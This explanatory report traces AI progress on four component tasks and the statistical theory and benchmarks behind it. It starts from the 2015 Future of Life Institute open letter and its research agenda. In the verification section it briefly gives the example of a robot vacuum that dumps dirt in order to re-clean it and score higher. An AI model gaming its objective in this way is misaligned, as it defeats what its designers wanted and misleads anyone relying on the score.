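# From laboratory research to broad use: AI progress in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and question answering

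## Four component tasks and the 2015 argument built on them

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published an open letter about artificial intelligence (AI) research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. According to the letter, the field had concentrated for about twenty years on intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them, and had come to share the tools of probability and statistical learning with neighbouring fields such as control theory and neuroscience. Together with data and processing power, these shared tools had produced "remarkable successes in various component tasks". Its examples are speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering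 systems. The letter does not define "component task", but the term most naturally means a bounded ability, such as transcribing speech, that engineers can build and score separately from general intelligence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, drafted the letter and signed it first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute says Russell wrote the first draft with the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey. Other early signers included Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the three founders of DeepMind; and Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks was the basis for much of the recent progress. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer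 Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for years, also signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

The number of signatures is weak evidence about expert opinion because anyone could sign, as The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* pointed out when the count was in the hundreds. An editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), *AI Magazine*'s reprint of the letter, put the total at nearly 7,000, and the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 11,251. The institute checked signatures by email, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a person review them (Future of Life Institute, 2016), but checking that signers were real could not show that they knew anything about AI. The early signatures are stronger evidence. The letter came out of a conference of about 80 people in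 Puerto Rico, and essentially all of them had signed by the end, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015).

The open letter first appeared in January 2015, although the institute's page dates it 28 October 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it for the institute on 11 January. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduced the text the same day, with "over 70" signers, in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the news agency AFP ran *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) a day later. The October date is probably a clerical error connected with the institute's new website, which Conn mentions had launched by that month. The Future of Life Institute's page for the conference, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), also carries an October date, though the event took place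 from 2 to 5 January. The journal's record of the magazine reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives a third date, 31 December. Since the letter dates from January, the successes the signers had in mind were those of 2014 and earlier.

### The argument in four steps

The letter is only a few paragraphs long. Its argument goes like this:

1. Shared theoretical frameworks, data and computing power brought successes in component tasks.
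2. As these abilities left the laboratory and became economically valuable, a "virtuous cycle" took hold: even small improvements were worth large sums of money, which prompted more investment in research.
3. AI's impact on society will therefore grow.
4. Research on making AI robust and beneficial is therefore timely.

The signers made the second "therefore" explicit when they wrote that progress in AI "makes it timely" to work on social benefit as well as on capability. The first is a reconstruction. For step 3, they appealed to a "broad consensus" that research was progressing steadily and that its impact would probably increase. This came directly after the sentence about the investment cycle, but they did not explain how the two were connected.

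These are different kinds of claims, so evidence against one may not count against the others. Step 1 is a historical claim that can be checked against old test scores. Step 2 is an economic claim, which this report will test against the history of the four tasks as products, and step 3 is a forecast.

Step 4 concerns what people ought to do, and it doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. Even if AI's impact grows as the signers expected, robustness research is timely only if ordinary product development won't make capable systems robust anyway, and only if early work is worth more than the same work done later. A post that CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, published in the week of the letter supplies both premises. It says the challenges "will become harder the longer we wait" and "We can't assume we'll get it right by default." The post mostly asserts these premises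 rather than arguing for them. Its one example of a badly designed system misbehaving is the role of trading algorithms in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Whether success at component tasks supports a conclusion about safety is better judged after reviewing the record of the tasks themselves.

The four-step argument does not depend on human-level AI being close. The same post placed it decades away, "or possibly even centuries", and still urged people to start at once. The argument also does not depend on component tasks adding up to general intelligence, which Russell treated as a separate problem in the interview with Quanta Magazine. A person playing a video game thinks "I need to unlock the door" and then works out that this means fetching the key. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, had no such high-level actions to plan with,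 and it failed at games that called for them. Russell counted two or three gaps of this sort, which a lower error rate in speech recognition would not close. He could see no clear major obstacle to human-level AI once researchers had closed them.

### What Russell, Dewey and Tegmark added

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer document that accompanied the letter, described possible research. It repeated the passage on component tasks, then divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Some of the short-term priorities concern economics, such as which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and some concern law. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark remarked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of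 20,000 thank-you notes.

The computer science problems fall under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers specified. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something nobody wanted. Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it once it is running. The long-term priorities apply the same four headings to much more capable machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still has sections on validation and verification. Some of the same people are also still involved, with Russell, Dietterich, Hinton and Bengio all listed as authors on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

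Verification differs from validity because a system can have a flawless proof and still go wrong. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". But φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong thing to ask for. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again.

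Russell and colleagues also suggested that components could help with safety. If engineers build a system from distinct modules, guarantees about each module might combine into a guarantee about the whole. They acknowledged that this was far off. The field lacked the formal tools to describe the more complex designs, and the mathematical guarantees for learning systems held mostly in unrealistic settings and required impractically large samples.

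The long-term half of the agenda rests on a different argument from the letter's. The agenda says few researchers would claim with great confidence that the chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks is negligible. Experts had been wrong about such things before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The agenda argues that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment, as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

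One can write the reasoning as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that such machines arrive, *L* the loss if they go wrong, and *r* the share of that expected loss which research now would prevent. Spending an amount *c* makes sense when

*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

The insurance comparison emphasizes *p* and *L*, and if *L* is large enough, the case looks easy. The comparison is weakest on *r*, because an insurer must pay under a contract, whereas research done decades before the machines exist may turn out to be about the wrong machines. The list of concrete research topics is in effect an answer to that worry, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the research would prevent. The insurance argument doesn't depend on the record in speech or vision, so a reader could accept it while doubting the letter's inference from component tasks, or accept the inference while doubting the insurance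 argument.

### The four tasks

A task in this field is usually a mapping from inputs to outputs. That is the definition in Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, and it fits four of the letter's six examples well:

| Task | Input | Output | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A recording of someone speaking | The words as text | Dictating a message to a phone |
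| Image classification | A picture | A label from a fixed list | Searching a photo collection for "dog" |
| Machine translation | Text in one language | Text in another with the same meaning | Reading a foreign news site in a browser |
| Question answering | A question, often with a passage to consult | An answer | Asking a phone when a museum opens |

The remaining two, autonomous vehicles and legged locomotion, produce movement that changes what the system perceives next, so nobody can score them fully against a stored list of right answers.

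The four tasks differ in how easy they are to score. A clear recording usually has one correct transcript. Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, giving each a probability. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes ImageNet, the best-known image collection, as having over 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. A sentence has many good translations, and a question may have several acceptable answers or none, so scoring translation and question answering involves more decisions about what counts as correct.

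### Training, testing and the meaning of a score

Speech recognition illustrates the terms researchers use to measure progress. To build a recogniser, engineers gather recordings with their correct transcripts. They use one part, the training set, to adjust the system, then score it on recordings they held back, the test set. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* explains that the purpose of machine learning is to handle data the system has not seen, and that a simple lookup would do if the training data contained every possible case. Engineers often keep a third portion for tuning, and *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) requires that none of the three overlap.

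A test set needs a scoring rule. The usual one for speech recognition is word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "meet me at the station at nine" and the system prints "night" for "nine", it has made one error in seven words, a WER of about 14%. A benchmark is a fixed test set with agreed answers and a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires that a community of researchers adopt it as a shared way of comparing methods.

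*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, with people who transcribed the same recordings. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the system had a WER of 5.15% and the human transcribers had 5.83%. Such results can lead to claims of human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as people on a stated test under a stated scoring rule.

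Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system had reached parity, which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores that human judges gave to machine and human translations of a test set. They added that parity in this sense did not mean error-free translation and did not automatically carry over to other subjects or language pairs. Under this definition, a system could also reach parity because the test was too small to detect a real difference. The researchers called parity an "important milestone", the common term for a published result that people widely take as a sign of progress, whether a record score or a claim to match humans.

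On noisy recordings, however, people did better than Deep Speech 2, with a WER of 11.84% against 21.59%. Noise roughly doubled the human error rate and increased the system's about fourfold. A difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The comparison illustrates this only roughly, because Baidu's engineers had not designed the experiment to measure shift and had added noise to some of the training recordings.

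*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a worse feature of the same failure. A recogniser trained only on clean speech will do very badly on noisy speech, yet often be highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of the paper's authors had seen this in systems they trained. The user then gets no warning that the speech is unlike what the system learned from.

Distribution shift connects the scores of component tasks to the safety agenda of 2015. A benchmark result is conditional, like a verification theorem, but has much weaker support. If the inputs resemble the test set, the error rate should be close to the measured one. Under distribution shift, that assumption, φ, is false. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that researchers should treat shift as a safety concern and not merely as a loss of performance. Shift also affects safety benchmarks themselves.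 In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one benchmark developer gave the example of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which had only recently become common online. The developers agreed that such shifts threaten the validity of their safety tests, but only one of them reported regularly updating a benchmark to keep up.

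## The statistical framework that the four tasks share

The "shared theoretical frameworks" in the Future of Life Institute's letter were mainly probability theory and statistical learning. The same mathematics defines good performance for a speech recogniser and a photo classifier, even if they share little code. The designer assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, then looks for the rule with the lowest average penalty.

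### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, introduces the idea with sea snails. Suppose someone has counted every abalone in a population and wants to guess a snail's sex from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is to choose whichever sex is more common among snails with that many rings. In the book's example, that means guessing male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. The rule is often wrong because the counts of males and females are close, but no other rule based on rings alone is wrong less often.

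In general, let *X* be the input, *Y* the correct output and *f* the rule that turns inputs into answers. A loss function gives the cost of answering *f*(*X*) when the truth is *Y*. Statisticians call the average cost over the whole population the expected loss, or risk:

*R*(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

A rule can treat every input separately, so it minimises the overall average by minimising the expected loss for each input *x*. That means choosing the answer *a* for which the following sum, taken over all possible correct outputs *y*, is smallest:

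Σ P(*y* | *x*) × loss(*a*, *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is correct given the input *x*. If the loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the sum is the probability that *a* is wrong, so the best answer is the most probable one.

The best answer can change greatly when some errors are worse than others. Hardt and Recht imagine a detector for a signal that is present one time in a million. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the detector should report the signal only when the evidence is about a million times more likely with the signal than without it. If a false alarm carries a penalty of 100 and a correct detection a reward of 1,000,000, a factor of about 100 is enough.

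The loss matters in speech recognition too, because word error rate counts wrong words, not wrong sentences. Suppose a recogniser gives "nice beach" a probability of 0.4, "my speech" 0.3 and "my peach" 0.3. "Nice beach" is the most likely transcript, but if it is wrong, both words are wrong, so its expected number of word errors is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. "My speech" shares a word with "my peach", so its expected number is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. A recogniser built to minimise word error rate should output "my speech", even though that transcript is less likely to be entirely right.

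### The noisy channel in speech and translation

To use the rule, engineers need P(*y* | *x*), and they can't get it for speech by counting, as one might with snails. There are too many possible sentences, and no two recordings are identical. A group at IBM found a way round this in the 1970s, as its leader Jelinek recounts in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), a talk on automatic speech recognition and machine translation. They borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. The speaker's words *W* are the message, and the sound *X* is what comes out of a noisy channel. Bayes' theorem gives

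P(*W* | *X*) = P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*X*)

The recogniser already has the sound, so P(*X*) is the same for every candidate *W* and makes no difference to which one comes out on top. The rule becomes: choose the *W* that maximises

P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that these words would produce this sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say these words. "I ate there" and "I eight there" sound identical, so only the language model can distinguish them, by giving the first a higher probability.

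Because the problem is split this way, the two models need different data. An acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, while a language model needs only text, which is much easier to find. IBM built its acoustic models from hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states.

Jelinek's group at first expected to base the language model on English grammar, but the linguist who promised to "just make a little grammar" never did. The group settled for a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it by counting how often the three occur together in a body of text. Raw counts would give a probability of zero to any good phrase that happened not to occur in the text, and the recogniser would then always get that phrase wrong. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

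In 1987 the group turned to translation. They pretended that a French speaker had an English sentence in mind, which the channel turned into French. The translator's job was to recover the English. Jelinek notes that the formula is the same as the one for speech except for the letters. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) derived it from the decision rule above, by which the chance of error is smallest if the system picks the most probable English sentence given the French.

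Brown and colleagues showed that a crude language model could often put the words of a short sentence in order on its own. They took 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words, jumbled each one, and used a trigram model to find the most probable order. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered another 8 without changing their meaning. The researchers had no doubt that it would have done worse on longer sentences.

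They estimated the translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires to be published in both English and French. The most likely French word for "hear" was *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" A person writing translation rules by hand would probably not have thought of that, but it is right only in a parliament, which shows that what a system learns depends on where its data came from.

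Most of IBM's rivals in speech recognition during the 1970s were part of a project run by ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought the best of their recognisers was Dragon, which used hidden Markov models. He was not a neutral judge, since IBM used the same approach and later hired Dragon's two creators, but other researchers came to agree with him. By 2009 the statistical approach dominated both speech recognition and translation, and researchers added linguistic knowledge where it fitted.

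Image classification and question answering use the same decision rule but don't need the channel. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can estimate P(label | image) directly if it can learn to from examples.

### Learning as minimising the average loss on examples

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs or speech. Engineers have *n* examples, each an input *x*ᵢ with its correct answer *y*ᵢ, and they replace the expected loss with the average loss on those examples:

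*R*ₛ(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Searching a family of rules for the one with the lowest average is empirical risk minimisation. For the average to stand in for the true risk, the examples should be independent draws from the same population the system will face. Even then a difference remains, which Hardt and Recht isolate with an identity that is trivially true:

true risk = average training loss + generalisation gap

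A program that memorises its training set has a training loss of zero, but its loss on new data may be far higher. A small gap between the two losses does not make a program useful, since one that gives the same answer to every input has almost no gap.

The obvious loss, one point per mistake, is a bad one to train on. A tiny adjustment to the system usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so it gives no hint about which direction is better, and finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable even for simple linear rules. Engineers therefore use a smoother substitute. For classification and for predicting words, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer:

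loss = −log P(correct answer | input)

With natural logarithms, a system that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. If that probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Spreading the probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. Average cross-entropy over a whole population is lowest when the system's probabilities match the true probabilities, which the decision rule requires.

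The system's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent starts with some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (gradient of the loss at the old *w*)

The gradient lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and *η* is a small step size. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch at a time. Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron was an early case, although the description in terms of gradients came later. It sorted images from a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors into two classes using a weighted sum of the pixels, and adjusted the weights whenever it misclassified an image.

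A perceptron has a single layer of weights, which makes the gradient easy to compute. A neural network has many layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. A weight in the first layer therefore affects the loss only through the later layers. Backpropagation computes all the gradients efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first.

A toy network with two weights shows the steps. It computes *h* = *w*₁ × *x* and then the output *w*₂ × *h*. If *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5.

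1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 6 − 5 = 1.
2. For *w*₂ it is 1 × *h* = 2.
3. For *h* it is 1 × *w*₂ = 3.
4. For *w*₁ it is the result of step 3 times *x*, which is 3.

With a step size of 0.01, *w*₁ falls to 1.97 and *w*₂ to 2.98. The output is now about 5.87 and the loss about 0.38. Step 4 reuses the result of step 3, which reduces computation enough to make the method practical for networks with millions of weights. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, because without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

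### Why learned features displaced hand-designed ones

A feature is a measurement that a system computes from the raw input before making a decision, such as whether a patch of an image contains an edge. For decades engineers designed features themselves and trained only the classifier that used them. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) recalls spending twelve years on a textbook of the older methods that was already somewhat obsolete when it came out in 2018, because deep learning had "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods". Speech researchers likewise moved from hand-engineered pipelines to networks trained as a whole to turn sound into text.

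The framework suggests an explanation. If a designed feature discards information that the task needs, training the later stages cannot recover it. Backpropagation carries the gradient back to the first layer, so the loss that trains the classifier also trains the features, and additional examples improve both.

But a designer's knowledge helps a lot when examples are scarce, because a network without it has to learn the same things from data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained standard image networks on ever smaller portions of ImageNet. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than random guessing. The researchers had removed some of the usual safeguards against memorising, so the exact number deserves little weight. Still, the result is a good reason to think that learned features could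 not have outperformed hand-designed ones before large labelled collections existed. Human design then moved from the features to the structure of the network, as with convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

### How error falls with more data

Hestness and colleagues, who worked at Baidu, wanted to know what a company gets for collecting more data. They divided training sets into portions that doubled in size, from around a thousandth of the data upwards, and looked for the best network at each size. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, the error followed the same kind of curve, a power law:

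*ε*(*m*) = *α* × *m*^*β* + *γ*

Here *ε* is the error on new data, *m* is the number of training examples, *α* depends on the problem and the model, and *γ* is the error that more data can't remove. The exponent *β* is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls.

| Task | What they measured | Exponent *β* | Data needed to halve it, if *γ* is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Share of wrong tokens (words or pieces of words) | −0.128 | About 225 times as much |
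| Language modelling, by word | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | Nearly 40,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | Cross-entropy | About −0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Share of wrong first guesses | −0.309 | About 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | −0.299 | About 10 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. It shows how steep the curves are, but it is not a practical plan. For language modelling, *γ* can't be zero because nobody can always predict the next word. The translation exponent is a projection from the measured points.

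These exponents don't show that images are easier than translation, because the two tasks are scored by different measures. Hestness and colleagues also scored their image networks by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the five best guesses. The exponent was then −0.488 instead of −0.309, for the same task and the same kind of network.

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data halves the error. Nearly all the measured curves were much flatter, and the theory did not explain why. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two very different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent.

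These regularities, which researchers call scaling laws, are relevant to the "virtuous cycle" of the 2015 letter because investors can use them to estimate what a given improvement will cost before paying for it. The cost of finding a better design is harder to estimate, since it depends on somebody having a good idea.

Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* dates the modern study of the subject to this work. Later researchers extended it in several directions:

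- **Model size.** *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treats error as a joint function of the amount of data and the size of the network. Earlier studies had found power laws in the data without a way to predict the error of a given model.
- **Causes.** According to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), merging image classes into broader ones leaves the exponent alone, while changing the images or adding noise to them changes it strongly. The *Scaling Laws Literature Review* finds most convincing the theories that tie the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. Intuitively, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line, but 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions.
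- **Testing.** *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) argues that researchers should judge a fitted curve by how well it predicts larger runs, since a curve can pass neatly through the points it was fitted to and still go wrong beyond them.

### One pretrained network for many tasks

In IBM's formula the language model had one job, which was to say how likely a string of words was. It has since grown into a system that can do all four tasks. Brown and colleagues had already written the probability of a sentence as a product:

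P(*s*₁ *s*₂ … *s*ₙ) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁ … *s*ₙ₋₁)

A language model therefore predicts each word from the words before it. IBM's trigram model used only the last two words, because most longer sequences never occur in the text and so have no counts. A large language model (LLM) replaces the table of counts with a neural network that can use thousands of earlier tokens. Training still minimises empirical risk, with the average cross-entropy of the next token as the loss.

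The supply of examples changed the most. At every position in a text, the correct answer is simply the token that follows. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that this freed training from human labelling, and companies collected whatever they could find on the internet. The Transformer, a network design much easier to enlarge than its predecessors, let them use it all.

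Engineers call this long first round of training pretraining. They can then apply the network to a task in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue gradient descent from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In prompting, they leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in the input. If the input is an English sentence followed by a request for a French translation, that translation is the most probable continuation. The training text contains many translations and answered questions, so a network that predicts such text well has to learn a good deal about how to translate and answer questions.

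Engineers were already reusing trained networks in vision, where they adapted networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs to other tasks. Birchfield's course notes, for example, adapt a pretrained network that loads in one line of code. The range of tasks was new. To add images and sound, engineers typically cut a picture into patches or a recording into short slices and convert each piece into a list of numbers in the format the network uses for tokens. The network can then estimate the probability of a transcript given a recording, or of an answer given a photograph and a question. It no longer needs a separate acoustic or translation model.

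However, the pretraining loss differs from the user's loss. Cross-entropy favors probable text, which can include popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning on answers that people judged to be good narrows the difference, but those judgements are still a proxy for what the user wants. In the terms of the 2015 research agenda, this is a problem of validity.

### What the theory guarantees

For a finished system, a test set gives a guarantee that is surprisingly strong. Suppose that each of *n* test items is simply right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) uses, limits the chance that the error on the test is far from the true error:

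P(|test error − true error| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *ε* gives √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 items. If a classifier gets 5% of those items wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error is between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The bound is the same regardless of how the classifier works or how many weights it has.

The bound is cautious, since for a true error near 5% the normal approximation gives a smaller margin of about 0.4 points. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many items. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says that many popular test sets have about 10,000 items, while thousands of papers a year present improvements of one point or less as important. Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing two systems item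 by item, but a difference in overall scores alone may be due to chance.

The guarantee also has conditions. The items must be independent, and 10,000 words from a few long recordings are not 10,000 independent items, since one speaker's accent affects them all. (Word error rate can even exceed 100%, if a system inserts enough extra words, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly.)

Developers also must not choose the system based on its test score. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if they test *k* systems on *n* items and chose those systems without looking at test scores, the margin of error grows only on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). For 1,000 systems and 10,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.3 points. If they choose each new system based on earlier scores, the worst case is on the order of √(*k* / *n*), or about 10 points for just 100 systems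 on the same number of items.

The most restrictive condition is that the test items come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A million clean recordings would have given a very precise estimate of Deep Speech 2's error on clean speech but no information about its error in noise. It's often unclear what the right distribution would be. Hardt and Recht ask the reader to imagine drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences. One would first have to decide whose sentences count, in which places and in which year.

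Statistical learning theory tries to bound the generalisation gap before testing, usually through a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. One such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the family can label in every possible way. A more flexible family needs more examples to achieve the same bound.

Deep networks are flexible enough to fit large sets of random labels, so the standard bounds are nearly useless for them. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that a guarantee might require trillions of examples where thousands are enough in practice. Larger networks also often generalise better, despite their higher dimension. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made a similar concession about learning guarantees in 2015. Engineers therefore mostly find out how well a deep network works by testing it.

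### Did theory lead the successes or follow them?

In statistical speech recognition and translation, theory came first. Jelinek and a colleague, Lalit Bahl, had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and Jelinek says it was no wonder they thought of the channel diagram immediately. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1949. Researchers soon dropped it, and in 1988 an anonymous conference reviewer of the IBM group's first translation results still objected that "The crude force of computers is not science." Brown and colleagues thought the true obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text rather than the theoretical objections. If so, it took about forty years for enough data and processing power to become available to use the theory, which fits the letter's list of causes well.

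With neural networks, by contrast, practice came before theory. Rosenblatt noticed in experiments that the perceptron made only a limited number of mistakes whenever a linear rule could separate the two classes, and the theorem came later. The wait for a theory of deep networks has been much longer. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about such a theory, but they concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. They compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it.

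Even the practice of testing departed from theory. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that statisticians prescribed locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

Simon and colleagues see theory beginning to help. Engineers can now tune some settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one, and they use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between data and model size. Scaling laws are only partly a success for theory, though, because Hestness and colleagues found theirs by measurement, and the exponents differed from those the available theory predicted.

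Much of the disagreement comes from using "theory" to mean both a way of posing a problem and an explanation of why the solution works. Expected loss and training on examples are part of posing the problem, and both were in place long before the successes. Hardt and Recht say that research in the decade after the perceptron had essentially all the ingredients of supervised learning. An explanation of why huge networks do well on new data was missing in 2015 and is still incomplete.

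The signers' claim about "frameworks" holds up in the first sense of the word. A shared framework in that sense also helps to explain why progress spread from task to task, since a group that had the formula for speech could apply it to French translation. In the second sense, the claim fails for deep learning. This weakens the 2015 argument, because engineers who can't explain why a system generalises have little basis for predicting where it will stop generalising. Simon and colleagues list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the things a mature theory should one day provide.

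## Shared test sets and competitions

Engineers can compare their systems' test results only if they use the same test. The 2015 letter lists frameworks, data and computing power as reasons for the progress, but does not mention shared tests, which were arguably as important.

The linguist Mark Liberman calls the usual arrangement the common task framework. Organisers publish a training set, competitors use it to train systems for the same task, and a referee runs each entry on a hidden test set. A program gives each entry one score, such as its word error rate, and the scores determine the ranking. In one famous competition of this kind, Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted customers' film ratings. Many later benchmarks published the test set as well.

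### Why funders came to insist on common tests

In the early 1960s the US government funded research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. In 1964 the funding agencies set up a review committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs. The committee concluded that nobody had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text by computer without human editing, and that nobody would soon (ALPAC, 1966).

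In one study, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Correcting the output by hand made it expensive. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33.

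The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that they were more readable than the output of ten years later. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) considers this comparison unfair, because the demonstration system was built to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to translate text that nobody had prepared them for. The demonstration had misled people for the same reason, since good results on examples chosen by the developers are little evidence of how a system will handle others. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging" and put practical methods for evaluating translations first on its list of ways to improve translation.

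According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Work did not all stop at once. Georgetown's funding had already ended in 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Hutchins thinks US research on machine translation itself may have received closer to $12–13 million, since much of the money probably went on computer equipment.

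Pierce attacked speech recognition next, in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. Its abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), the electrical engineers' association, begins: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." Pierce complained that most researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers". He also cited the psychologist William James's observation that much of what we think we hear comes from memory. James's point has held up better than Pierce's pessimism. IBM's language model supplied a crude version of that memory by counting word sequences.

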